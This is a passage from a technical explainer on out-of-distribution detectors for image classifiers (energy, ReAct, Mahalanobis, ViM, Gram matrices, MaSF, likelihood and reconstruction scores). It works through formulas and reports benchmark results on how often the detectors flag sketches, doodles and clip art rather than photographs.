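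The best cap tested on ResNet-50 was 1.00, which leaves 90% of the feature values on in-distribution images unchanged. With energy as the score, it raised the average catch rate from 41.6% to 68.6% over photographs of plants and animals, two sets of scenes and a set of textures. The catch rate rose from 44.3% to 79.6% on plants and animals, but only from 46.3% to 52.7% on textures. A much lower cap, which left only 10% of the values unchanged, cut classification accuracy from about 75% to about 1%.

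*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced ASH, which also edits an image's features as the image passes through the network. ASH removes a large share of the features and lightly adjusts the rest. The network then continues as usual, and the detector computes the energy score. Both methods work on a trained classifier without retraining it.

Neither method tests specifically for drawings, and it isn't clear that drawings cause the problem ReAct fixes. Sun and colleagues observed the peaks on photographs of unfamiliar subjects and on random noise. A dense ink drawing might cause peaks too. A faint pencil outline may instead produce weak features throughout, and a cap doesn't change values already below it.

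### Distances between features

Some detectors skip the logits and compare an image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far an image is from the nearest class average:

score = max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature list of class c, and Σ is a matrix that describes how widely features spread around their class averages. The inverse of Σ gives less weight to deviations in directions where training images vary a lot. If the features of horse photographs have a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another, a sketch loses 3²/9 = 1 point for deviating by 3 units in the first direction and 3²/1 = 9 points for deviating by the same amount in the second.

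Lee and colleagues object to softmax because it can assign high confidence to images far from the boundary between two classes. An image far beyond all the horse photographs, on the side away from the donkeys, gets a high probability of "horse" because it is clearly not a donkey. Its large distance from the average horse shows that it is unusual.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Its results have been erratic, and a good result with one network is little evidence of a good result with another. On a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with images of house numbers, it had a catch rate of 54.5% using the last features alone, against 32.5% for softmax. Adding earlier layers and an ODIN-style pixel shift raised this to 96.4%. On ImageNet, its average AUROC in the *ReAct* tests was only 55.5% with ResNet-50,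 barely better than guessing. In those tests, ResNet-50 gave 85.0% on textures and 42.4% on one set of scenes, while MobileNet, a smaller network, gave 33.1% on the textures and 86.3% on the scenes.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features and found that they did not follow the assumed bell shape. Their own score needs no such assumption. It first rescales every feature list to length 1, z = h / ‖h‖, and then takes the distance to the k-th closest training image:

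score = −‖z − z_(k)‖

The detector used k = 50 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, so an image needs 50 training images nearby, not just one, to score well. It caught an average of 70.9% of out-of-distribution images, against 62.1% for the Mahalanobis score on the same network.

Sun and colleagues name the rescaling as one of the keys to the method's success. It turns the feature lists (6, 8) and (3, 4) into the same list, (0.6, 0.8), so the score reflects the proportions of the features but not their overall strength.

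### ViM, a score that combines features and logits

The logits leave out part of what the features contain. A network with 2,000 features and 1,000 classes reduces each image's features to half as many logits, so different features can produce the same logits. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which researchers changed an image drastically but confined the change in its features to directions that the weights ignore. The image no longer resembled anything in the training data, but the classifier was still confident about its class, and no score based only on logits can detect such a change.

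ViM looks for it with a measure called the residual. The detector first finds the directions in which the features of the training images vary most, which together form the principal space. The residual is the length of whatever part of an image's features lies outside that space. ViM multiplies it by a constant α, chosen so that on training images the result is on average as large as the top logit, and treats it as the logit of an extra class, "none of these". With the sign arranged so that a higher score means more in-distribution, ViM ranks images by

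score = log Σ_j exp(logit_j) − α · residual

If the clear photograph of the horse has an energy of 9.00 and a scaled residual of 9, its score is 0. Another image with the same logits but a scaled residual of 14 scores −5, although the classifier gives "horse" the same probability for both.

ViM reached an average AUROC of 90.9% on four sets of unfamiliar images with one ImageNet network, compared with 86.6% for the best competing method. According to Wang and colleagues, the residual alone isn't enough because it ignores which class an image resembles. It also did worse on photographs of plants and animals, where the difference between known and new species can be subtle.

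For drawings, the residual is the most promising term so far, because an unusual style might well produce combinations of features that photographs rarely produce. But any unusual combination can increase the residual, so a photograph of an unfamiliar texture can have a large one too. A drawing whose features resemble those of ordinary photographs will have a small residual.

### Generalized ODIN's built-in divisor

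All the scores so far work with an ordinary classifier. Generalized ODIN changes the classifier itself. Softmax can be overconfident because it in effect divides by the probability that the image is in-distribution, and Hsu and colleagues wanted the network to compute the two parts of that division separately. They therefore define each logit as a quotient:

logit_i = h_i(x) / g(x)

The numerator h_i(x) is a score for class i, not the list of features. It should behave like the probability that the image is in-distribution and shows class i, and the divisor g(x) should behave like the probability that the image is in-distribution. In the version they found most robust, h_i is the cosine similarity between the image's features and a list of weights learned for class i, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The divisor is a number between 0 and 1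 that the network computes from the same features.

Suppose a photograph of a horse has h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and g = 0.1. Dividing h by g gives logits of (9, 2, 1). A sketch might have h = (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) and g = 0.05, which gives logits of (8, 4, 2) and a 98% probability of "horse". The probability is high despite the weak match because g is small. The detector therefore uses the largest h_i as its score instead of the final probability, which gives 0.9 for the photograph and 0.4 for the sketch. It can also use g.

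The network is trained without OOD images, so it has to learn the separate roles of h and g indirectly. It can reduce its training loss by raising h for the correct class or by lowering g. When a training photograph is unusual, h may not rise as easily as it does for a typical one, but the network can still reduce the loss by lowering g. Hsu and colleagues hope that g will also be low for images more unusual than any in the training set, but they say that the structure encourages h and g to take on these roles without guaranteeing it. In their tests with a CIFAR-100 classifier, g and one version of h did poorly until the team added stronger measures against overfitting.

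The method is also not designed to separate the two kinds of shift. Hsu and colleagues note that a model generally can't tell a familiar object in a new style from a new object, and they use one estimate, the probability of being in-distribution, for both. A low h therefore doesn't show whether the image has a new style, like the horse sketch, or a new object, like a photograph of a teapot.

### What happens to the features of a sketch

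A pencil sketch of a horse lacks the brown of the coat, the fine texture of the hair and the grass that horses usually stand on. It keeps mostly the outline and some internal lines. How much this changes the features depends on how much the network relied on the missing parts.

Many networks rely heavily on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always chose the class of the shape, whereas standard networks trained on ImageNet more often chose the class of the texture. People also did better than the networks on sketches, silhouettes and edge images, which is consistent with a reliance on texture because all three keep the shape but lose most of the texture. These experiments measured which class a network chose, but did not measure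 changes in its features or in any detector's score.

The scores suggest three things that could happen to the features.

A sketch could weaken the features without otherwise changing them. If it halves every feature of the clear photograph, and the constants b_i are zero, the logits fall from (9, 2, 1) to (4.5, 1, 0.5). Energy drops from 9.00 to 4.55, so the sketch is easy to detect from energy or from the largest logit alone. The softmax probability only falls from 0.999 to 0.954. Two of the more sophisticated detectors would miss the sketch. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't change at all, because rescaling to length 1 undoes the halving. ViM's score hardly changes, from 9.00 − 9 = 0.00 to 4.55 − 4.5 = 0.05, because its residual halves too.

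The features could also resemble those of another class. Dense parallel hatching on a drawing of a horse might activate features that normally respond to a zebra's stripes. The "zebra" logit would then be high, and the features would lie close to those of zebra photographs. If the match is close enough, every score described here will be high, and the classifier will label the horse a zebra with high confidence.

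Or the sketch could keep the features that identify a horse and add others that photographs seldom produce, such as a response to bare paper crossed by thin lines. If the weights give these added features no influence on the class scores, the classifier stays confident and correct. The energy score then stays high, but the residual and the distances may reveal the change. Whether flagging the sketch is a success or a false alarm depends on the task.

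Real sketches probably mix all three effects. The classifier can be confident in its predicted class under any of them, so confidence alone doesn't show that the style didn't affect the network.

| Score | What it measures | How a drawing can still score high |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | how far the top class leads the others | one class leads clearly, even on weak evidence |
| Largest logit | the strength of the evidence for the top class | its lines strongly activate the features of one class |
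| Energy | the total evidence for all classes | one logit is high, or very many are moderate |
| ODIN | the top class's average lead, and how easily small pixel changes increase it | the lead is wide, and pixel changes widen it further |
| Energy after ReAct | the total evidence once no feature can exceed the cap | many moderate features support a class |
| Mahalanobis | distance from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread | it differs from photographs only where they vary a lot |
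| Nearest neighbours | difference in the proportions of features from the k-th closest training image | its features are weaker but keep their proportions |
| ViM | the total evidence, minus whatever lies outside the usual feature space | its features stay within that space |
| Generalized ODIN (h) | how well the features match one class's learned weights | its features point towards one class |

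### Why a more obvious change can be harder to detect

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images, some of which contained marks that the classifier had never seen, such as ink on skin. Most detectors found the marks more easily when their colour resembled that of the object the classifier had learned to examine. This is a systematic exception to the natural expectation that an image will score lower the less it looks like the training photographs.

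With a skin lesion classifier, for instance, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for images with red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for images with black ink. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white often missed someone in a black gorilla suit.

To check whether the gap was due to the colour of the mark or to some other difference between the images, Anthony and colleagues recoloured colour charts in the skin photographs, and found the gap again. They also added small squares to chest X-rays. When the classifier had learned from normal X-rays, in which the heart is bright, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect. The features a network has learned therefore affect which oddities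 a detector can find.

AUROC fell most for detectors based on features. On the real skin images, it was an average of 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones. The average drop was 1.5 points for detectors that use the network's outputs or the layer just before them. In this study, the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores belong to the first group, and ViM and ReAct to the second. On images of metal nuts, the nearest-neighbour AUROC fell from 71.0% to 36.9%, so nuts marked in a dissimilar colour tended to score as more normal than clean ones, although this test had only 16 marked images.

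Anthony and colleagues attribute the drop to how widely the features vary. Differences in the colour of the marks tended to lie along directions in which the training images varied widely (a correlation of 0.47), and the Mahalanobis formula divides by that variation. A large change in colour can therefore lower an image's score very little, just as the deviation of 3 units lowered it by 1 point instead of 9. When they removed the five directions most sensitive to colour, the gap narrowed for several feature-based detectors. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, narrowing the gap for some detectors and widening it for others.

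The same mechanism could affect drawings. Photographs in ImageNet vary greatly in colour and brightness, so being black and white may change a sketch's Mahalanobis score very little, even though a person would notice it first. The loss of texture might change the score more, if the features of photographs vary less in that respect. This extrapolates from small marks on medical and industrial images to a change that covers the whole picture, so it might not hold. When colour charts filled more than a tenth of a skin photograph, detectors found them easily whatever their colour.

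## Do detectors that model style or the image itself react differently?

They do, though not always usefully. Detectors that use a classifier's earlier layers are sensitive to texture, and in tests with small networks they flagged most drawings. Detectors that model the image itself can instead wrongly score a plain sketch as more normal than a photograph.

Earlier layers are a natural place to look for style. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) reconstructed images from the output of individual layers in a network trained to recognise objects. They recovered the pixels almost perfectly from the earlier layers, but from the later ones they recovered only the objects and their arrangement, not the pixel detail. Most of the scores in the previous section come from the final layers, where much of this detail is lost.

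### The Gram matrix as a measure of style

Each layer of such a network applies many filters at every position in the image. One filter might respond to brown, for example, and another to fine hair. The responses of one filter across all positions form a channel. The Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels, i and j, responds at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Here F_ik is the response of channel i at position k. The table shows the entry for one pair of channels in invented images with four positions, numbered from left to right.

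| Image | "Brown" channel | "Fine hair" channel | Gram entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown horse on the left | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Brown horse on the right | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Brown barn to the left of a grey horse | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Pencil sketch of a horse | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first two images have the same entry because the sum runs over all positions and so discards the layout. It keeps only texture, meaning which colours, strokes and patterns occur together.

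Gatys and colleagues used the Gram matrix to repaint photographs. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image's Gram matrices were close to those of a painting and its features in a higher layer were close to those of a photograph. They used this method to render a riverfront in Tübingen in the style of Turner, van Gogh and Munch. The buildings stayed where they were, while the colours and local structure came from the painting. Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that the separation of content and style isn't complete, because usually no image matches both targets perfectly. *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) uses the same idea to classify artworks by style.

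### Gram matrices as a detector

Sastry and Oore (2019) turned this measure into a detector in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*. They look for a mismatch between the class a network predicts and the activity that led to the prediction. If the network labels an image "dog" but its layers respond in a way they never did to training images of dogs, the image is probably OOD.

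The detector first goes through the training photographs and records the lowest and highest value of every Gram entry for each predicted class. For a new image, it takes the ranges of the class that the network predicts and measures how far each entry v lies outside its range:

- deviation = 0 if min ≤ v ≤ max
- deviation = (min − v) / |min| if v < min
- deviation = (v − max) / |max| if v > max

Suppose an entry ranges from 10 to 50 over all the training photographs labelled "horse". A new image's deviation for that entry is 0 if its value is 30, 0.8 if it is 2, and 0.5 if it is 75. The detector adds up the deviations within each layer and divides the sum by the layer's average sum on held-out ordinary images, so that layers with many channels don't dominate. It then adds the results across layers and reverses the sign to get the score.

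Sastry and Oore found that many tiny responses could add up to an entry that looks normal, so they also compute versions of the matrix that emphasise strong responses. They raise every response to a power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of the result, for every p from 1 to 10. When p = 1, a channel that responds with 0.1 at 100 positions has a diagonal entry of 1, and so does a channel that responds with 1 at a single position. When p = 2, the first channel's entry is 0.1 and the second's is still 1.

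With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 97.6% of house-number images, while the highest class probability caught 50.5%. On CIFAR-100, whose tiny photographs look like CIFAR-10's but show other classes, it caught only 32.9%, about the same as the highest class probability (33.3%). A detector of style should behave roughly this way, working well when images look different and badly when only the subject is new.

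Two other results support this. Lower layers were more useful than higher ones in every combination of network and images that Sastry and Oore tested. The CIFAR-10 detector also caught 99.6% of a set of scenes when the photographs had been shrunk to size, but 89.8% when they had been cropped. Shrinking alters fine texture, which may explain part of the difference, although a crop also shows less of the scene.

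### Is it really style that the detector measures?

The name "Gram matrix" suggests that the detector works because it captures artistic style, but two experiments make this doubtful.

Sastry and Oore tested only the diagonal of the matrix (i = j), which measures how strongly each channel responds on its own. Excluding the hard tests between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average catch rate was 95.4%, compared with 95.7% for the full matrix. The other entries, which measure which channels respond together and so distinguish a brown horse from a brown barn beside a grey horse, therefore added only 0.3 percentage points.

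Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, went further and replaced the Gram matrix with the largest response in each channel. In their simplified version of the detector, this raised the average catch rate from 89.3% to 91.7%, though the Gram matrix did better on some image sets. Keeping the matrix but dropping the step that measures deviations from the usual range cut the average to 54.6%. They suggest that the method's success comes more from that step than from its link with style.

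A sketch could easily trigger either version, since removing a coat's texture weakens individual channels as well as pairs of them. Blur, heavy noise or anything else that pushes a channel outside its usual range could do the same, so a high detection rate on sketches wouldn't show that the detector can tell a drawing from a bad photograph.

### MaSF, which combines many small tests

Haroush and colleagues' own detector, MaSF, treats every channel as a separate statistical test. The name stands for Max-Simes-Fisher, after its three steps.

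**Max.** The detector takes the largest response in each channel and compares it with the largest responses for training images from the predicted class. The p-value is the share of those images with a response at least as extreme. If the "fine hair" channel responds more weakly to a sketch than to 99% of horse photographs, its p-value is 0.01. Unusually strong responses also get low p-values.

The detector uses the Simes method to combine the p-values of a layer's m channels. It sorts them from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by m/i, and keeps the smallest result. For example, four channels with p-values of 0.01, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 give 0.04, 0.40, 0.67 and 0.80, so the layer's value is 0.04. One very odd channel is enough to make the whole layer look odd, but the multiplication accounts for how often a layer with many channels contains an odd one by chance.

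**Fisher.** The detector combines the layers with the formula

T = −2 Σ_l log q_l

where q_l is the value for layer l. Three layers at 0.04, 0.10 and 0.50 give 12.4, while three layers at 0.50 give 4.2. Moderate evidence from several layers thus adds up. Finally, the detector compares T with its values on held-out photographs of the same class, which gives a p-value for the whole image. This serves as the score, since a high p-value means that the image looks ordinary.

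Using the Simes rule within layers and the Fisher rule across them gave an average catch rate of 96.4% on small photographs and house numbers, compared with 90.1% for the reverse. Haroush and colleagues take this to mean that an unusual image disturbs only a few channels in a layer, or several closely related ones, but tends to disturb many layers. When they used a single layer near the end of the network, the best average was 64.7%.

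P-values also allow a guarantee on false alarms that ordinary thresholds lack. If the detector tests an image against every class and flags it only when the largest p-value is at most 0.05, it should wrongly flag no more than 5% of in-distribution images. Testing only the predicted class takes less computation, but the classifier's mistakes can add to the false alarms. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the upper limit rises to 14.5% (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.10). Neither version guarantees how many sketches the detector will catch.

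Sastry and Oore tested no drawings or paintings, but Haroush and colleagues ran both the Gram detector and MaSF on drawings from DomainNet. With one CIFAR-10 network, MaSF detected 94.5% of the sketches. MaSF is also much faster. On a small network meant for phones and similar devices, computing the Gram statistics took about 32 times as long as running the network, while computing MaSF's took slightly less time than running the network.

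### Intermediate layers in newer models

More recent results for early layers are less favourable. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined seven kinds of large vision model. They passed each layer's features straight to the model's final classification step and used the highest class probability as that layer's score. Most models did best at the final layer, and early layers did badly on their own.

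Averaging the scores of several layers helped some models, most of all CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. The gains usually came from combining three to six layers. Since the best combination differs between datasets, the method tries many on unlabelled in-distribution images and picks the one whose scores cluster most tightly, as measured by entropy. For one version of CLIP with ImageNet's classes, this raised the average catch rate on four sets of photographs from 54.4% to 71.0%. Ordinary transformers trained on labelled images hardly improved.

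The gains were also uneven. With another version of CLIP, the catch rate rose from 42.7% to 74.5% on textures but fell from 62.6% to 54.4% on one set of scenes.

The weak early layers seem to contradict Sastry and Oore, who found them the most informative. The disagreement is partly explained by what each study measures. Meza De la Jara and colleagues measure how clearly a layer's output indicates a class, and an early layer that responds to edges and colours contains little information about that. Sastry and Oore measure whether a layer's responses are unusually strong or weak, which doesn't require any information about the class. The studies also use different networks and test images, which may contribute to the disagreement.

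The 2025 figures come from photographs. The gain on textures suggests that middle layers might also help with drawings, but that is a guess. A clear sketch of a horse could point to "horse" at every layer, and averaging the layers would then still make it look normal.

### Likelihood, and why a sketch can look more normal than a photograph

The detectors above all need a classifier, but a generative model of images can learn from unlabelled photographs alone. It assigns a likelihood, p(x), to any new image, and the obvious way to use it as a detector is to flag images with low likelihood.

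One kind of generative model works through an image value by value and predicts each from those before it:

p(x) = Π_i p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Because these probabilities are tiny, researchers convert them to bits, −log₂ p(x), and divide by the number of colour values in the image. The result is in bits per dimension, and a low value means a high likelihood. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so 3.5 bits per dimension comes to 10,752 bits for the whole image.

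The method fails badly on some image sets. According to Sastry and Oore, Nalisnick and colleagues found that several types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on.

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to image simplicity. They took a model trained on CIFAR-10 and ran it on a dozen image sets. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters and digits on empty backgrounds. Colourful photographs with busy backgrounds had lower likelihoods, and random noise had the lowest.

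To test the explanation, they took images of random noise and averaged them over larger and larger blocks, which made them simpler without adding recognisable content. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew. They also measured the size of each image after compressing it with a standard lossless compressor, such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9. A detector that used only compressed size would therefore have done about as well as the generative model.

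In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a model that predicts each value from its neighbours learns to predict similar values. White paper fits this pattern perfectly, so most of a pencil sketch is easy to predict, even for a model that has never seen one. The lines are harder to predict, but they cover a small part of the page.

### Correcting for simplicity

Serrà and colleagues correct the likelihood by comparing the model's cost with the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

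score = L(x) − cost(x)

Two invented images show the effect.

| | Photograph | Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost under the model | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Compressed size | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Compressed size minus cost | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The sketch looks more normal than the photograph when judged only by the number of bits the model needs, but the correction reverses the order. The model needs fewer bits than the general-purpose compressor for the photograph because it has learned about photographs. It needs twice as many bits as the compressor for the sketch, so that learning doesn't help there.

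The score is effectively a likelihood ratio. A compressor that stores an image in L bits acts like a model that gives it a probability of 2^(−L), so the subtraction compares a model specialized in photographs with a general-purpose compressor. This suggests a natural threshold of zero, where an image counts as OOD if the compressor gives it a higher probability than the photograph model does.

For the model Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 8.3% on house numbers, far worse than guessing. The correction raised it to 95.0%. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the correction raised AUROC from 0.1% to 100%. These characters have thin strokes on an empty background and are the closest thing in the tests to line drawings, so the reversal probably applies to simple sketches too. However, they aren't pictures of objects, and Serrà and colleagues shrank every image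 to 32 × 32 pixels, which would blur many of the lines in a detailed drawing.

The correction is less promising for paintings. An oil painting with shading and visible brushwork may be about as complex as a photograph, in which case simplicity would not raise its likelihood and correcting for complexity would not help. Detection would then depend on whether the model had learned something specific to photographs. On another set of varied small photographs, the corrected AUROC was 71.6% with Glow and only 58.9% with a second model, which suggests that fine differences between image sets are hard to detect this way.

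### Typicality and other corrections

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a different remedy, based on the fact that the most probable outcome can be very unusual. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which takes only 74 bits to encode. But nearly all real sequences contain about 60 heads, and one with exactly 60 takes 97 bits. A run of 100 heads is therefore suspicious because it is much more probable than a typical sequence.

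A typicality test therefore flags images whose cost is far from the average in either direction:

score = −|cost(x) − average cost|

If photographs average 3.5, the invented sketch scores −2.3 and stands out. A photograph of clear sky would also stand out if its value were as low as the sketch's, and a painting with a value of 3.5 would get a perfect score of 0.

Nalisnick and colleagues designed their test for batches of images, but *SR-OOD* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a version that tests one image at a time. With a model trained on photographs of faces, this version had an AUROC of 98.2% on house numbers but only 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and 60.2% on upside-down faces. An upside-down face has the same colours and textures as an upright one, so its log-likelihood may well be close to the average too. None of these image sets consists of drawings, so the prediction for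 sketches is based on the formula rather than on these results.

Another correction, by Ren and colleagues, compares the main model with a second model that is trained on randomly altered copies of the data and mostly captures background. Sastry and Oore describe its purpose as cancelling out stylistic factors and leaving those related to the subject. That could suit new-class detection, where a horse sketch should pass, but it would be a strange choice for finding drawings. The correction also did poorly with the face model, with an AUROC of 2.8% on house numbers.

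### Rebuilding the image

A reconstruction detector uses an encoder to reduce an image to a short code and a decoder to turn the code back into an image. It treats a large difference between the original and the copy as a sign that the image is OOD. If the encoder and decoder were trained only on photographs, one might expect them to distort a drawing.

The weakness is that copying requires little knowledge of the subject. Sun and colleagues argue that a model trained to reproduce its input drifts towards copying low-level detail, which works for unfamiliar images as well. They therefore black out a rectangle or shrink the image first, so that the model has to fill in the missing area or detail. A model trained on faces tends to turn damaged pictures of other things into something face-like with similar colours.

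They also compare two kinds of error. The pixel error is the sum of the squared differences in colour between the two images. The perceptual error is the difference between their features in another trained network. The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Task | Error | House numbers | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole image | perceptual | 70.0% | 74.6% |
| Fill in a blacked-out area | perceptual | 86.4% | 75.9% |
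| Restore a shrunken image | perceptual | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Restore a shrunken image | pixel | 26.9% | 38.0% |

The last row shows the same failure as likelihood. An AUROC of 26.9% means that the model usually reconstructed the house numbers more closely than the photographs, although it had learned only from photographs.

A plain line drawing could have the same advantage. If the model gets every pixel of a photograph wrong by 0.05, the average squared error is 0.0025. In a drawing, it might reproduce the white paper exactly and get only the lines wrong, by 0.2. If the lines cover 3% of the page, the average squared error is 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012, less than half that of the photograph, because the blank paper lowers the average. Perceptual error should be less vulnerable to this, because features respond more to lines than to blank paper. Shrinking the drawing first could also erase thin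 lines that the model can't restore, though a cartoon with bold outlines and flat colours might survive almost intact.

This is inference, since Sun and colleagues report no test of a photograph-trained model on drawings. They instead trained models on pictures of Pokémon, which are cartoon creatures, and all three versions separated these pictures from CIFAR-10's photographs with an AUROC above 99%. That result is weak evidence about the opposite direction, because a model trained only on cartoons may handle the detail in photographs poorly, while one trained on photographs may handle flat colour easily.

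Diffusion models offer another way to damage and repair an image. They learn to remove random noise from training images, and *Diffusion Denoising Process for Perceptron Bias in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) is one attempt to use this process for detection. In a simple design, the detector mixes the image x with noise ε,

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

then has the model remove the noise and measures how far the result is from the original. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. At a = 0.9, the image keeps 95% of its strength and the noise has a strength of 32%. At a = 0.1, these figures are swapped.

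The noise level probably matters a great deal for drawings, although this too is inferred from the mechanism and not tested. With little noise, the outline and blank paper remain visible, and the model may restore a sketch as easily as a photograph. With heavy noise, the model has to fill in most of the detail from what it learned, so it might give a sketched horse a photographic coat, producing a large error. But it would also generate new detail for a photograph of a horse, raising that error as well. The detector works only if, at some noise level, reconstruction changes the sketch more than the photograph.

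## How many sketches, cartoons and paintings do detectors catch in tests?

In the most direct test, with detectors set to accept 95% of photographs, the best detector caught 37.5% of sketches of known classes and 83.1% of crude doodles. Clip art, the closest thing to cartoons in these tests, seems to be harder to catch than either. The three studies that compare styles in this way did not test paintings separately, so they provide only indirect evidence of how well detectors catch them.

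### Classifiers trained only on photographs

Hsu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a standard mid-sized network, on DomainNet photographs of 173 classes, cropped and resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The ordinary classifier got 73.6% of test photographs right. They then tested the detectors on sketches, infographics and doodles, some from the same 173 classes and some from the other 172. They counted everything except photographs of the 173 known classes as OOD, and tuned none of the detectors on OOD images. The table gives catch rates at 95% acceptance, averaged over three training runs.

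| Images | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches, known classes | 20.1% | 31.2% | 7.3% | 37.5% |
| Sketches, new classes | 25.2% | 36.8% | 7.6% | 44.1% |
| Infographics, known classes | 23.5% | 27.8% | 21.6% | 45.4% |
| Infographics, new classes | 24.8% | 31.7% | 21.9% | 49.6% |
| Doodles, known classes | 21.1% | 79.9% | 3.4% | 83.1% |
| Doodles, new classes | 22.1% | 83.6% | 2.4% | 86.6% |
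| Photographs, new classes | 15.3% | 15.4% | 5.1% | 14.0% |

Even Generalized ODIN failed to flag 625 of every 1,000 sketches of known classes. The team that tested it also developed it, so an independent test on sketches would be useful.

Softmax caught between 20% and 24% of the known-class images in every style, although doodles look far less like photographs than most infographics do. ODIN starts from the same logits but caught nearly four times as many doodles. This may be because one class often scores clearly above the others on a doodle, even though the evidence for it is weak. The top probability is then high, but the average gap between the logits is small, and ODIN's high temperature makes its score depend more on that gap. ODIN's pixel shift may also have contributed.

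The Mahalanobis score did worst, and on doodles it caught fewer than the 5% that random scores would catch. Its AUROC for the same doodles was 67.4%, compared with 50% for random scores. Doodles tended to score lower than photographs, but hardly any fell below the threshold, which was set to flag the lowest-scoring 5% of photographs. The detector caught 100% of images made of random noise, so it wasn't simply broken.

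Generalized ODIN flagged more images when only the style changed than when only the subject changed. This threshold is set to flag 5% of photographs of known classes. At that setting, the detector flagged 14.0% of photographs of new classes, 37.5% of sketches of known classes and 44.1% of sketches of new classes.

### Clip art is harder

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, ran a similar test on clip art and doodles. Their method learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything outside that class. Training pushes the features of horse photographs away from the "not a horse" point, while a second rule keeps all features within a bounded region. The known classes end up around the edge of this region, and unfamiliar images should stay nearer the middle. An image's score is the distance from its features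 to the farthest reciprocal point. The table below shows results for a stronger version, which also trains on images that another network generates to confuse the classifier.

Chen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 DomainNet classes, but at 80 × 80 pixels, while Hsu and colleagues used 224-pixel images. Chen and colleagues report AUROC but no catch rates, so the table compares the two studies by AUROC. All the drawings show known classes.

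| Images | Softmax, 224 px | ODIN, 224 px | Mahalanobis, 224 px | Generalized ODIN, 224 px | Softmax, 80 px | Reciprocal points, 80 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 66.4% | 72.7% |
| Sketches | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Infographics | 79.6% | 82.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Doodles | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
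| Paintings | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% | 72.3% | 75.2% |

Both teams tested softmax on doodles and on photographs of new classes, and their results differ by only 0.9 points on doodles and 2.8 on photographs. Image size therefore probably matters little for softmax in this range, so the two teams' results can be roughly compared. Clip art was the hardest of the four styles, at 66.4% against 75.5% for sketches. Doodles were the easiest for ODIN and Generalized ODIN, but softmax and Mahalanobis did better on infographics, so the order of difficulty depends on the detector.

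Every version that Chen and colleagues tested had a lower AUROC for clip art of known classes than for photographs of new classes. These results don't support their conclusion, which Hsu's team also reached, that a change of style is easier to detect than a change of subject.

### How much does shrinking the images explain?

Catch rates can be far higher with networks trained on CIFAR's tiny photographs. In the main tests by Haroush and colleagues, MaSF, which combines evidence from every layer, caught 97.8% to 99.7% of house numbers, scenes and other small photographs with CIFAR-10 networks. But CIFAR images are 32 × 32 pixels, while DomainNet's range from 180 × 180 to 640 × 880. A sketch 640 pixels wide would have to shrink to a twentieth of its width to fit a CIFAR network. A line 4 pixels thick would shrink to a fifth of a pixel, leaving a faint grey trace. The shrunken sketch might produce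 unusual features for reasons that have little to do with its being a drawing.

Shrinking can make even a photograph much easier to catch, as the Gram detector's results on scenes suggested. Hsu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 network on scene photographs from one collection, either cropped or shrunk to size.

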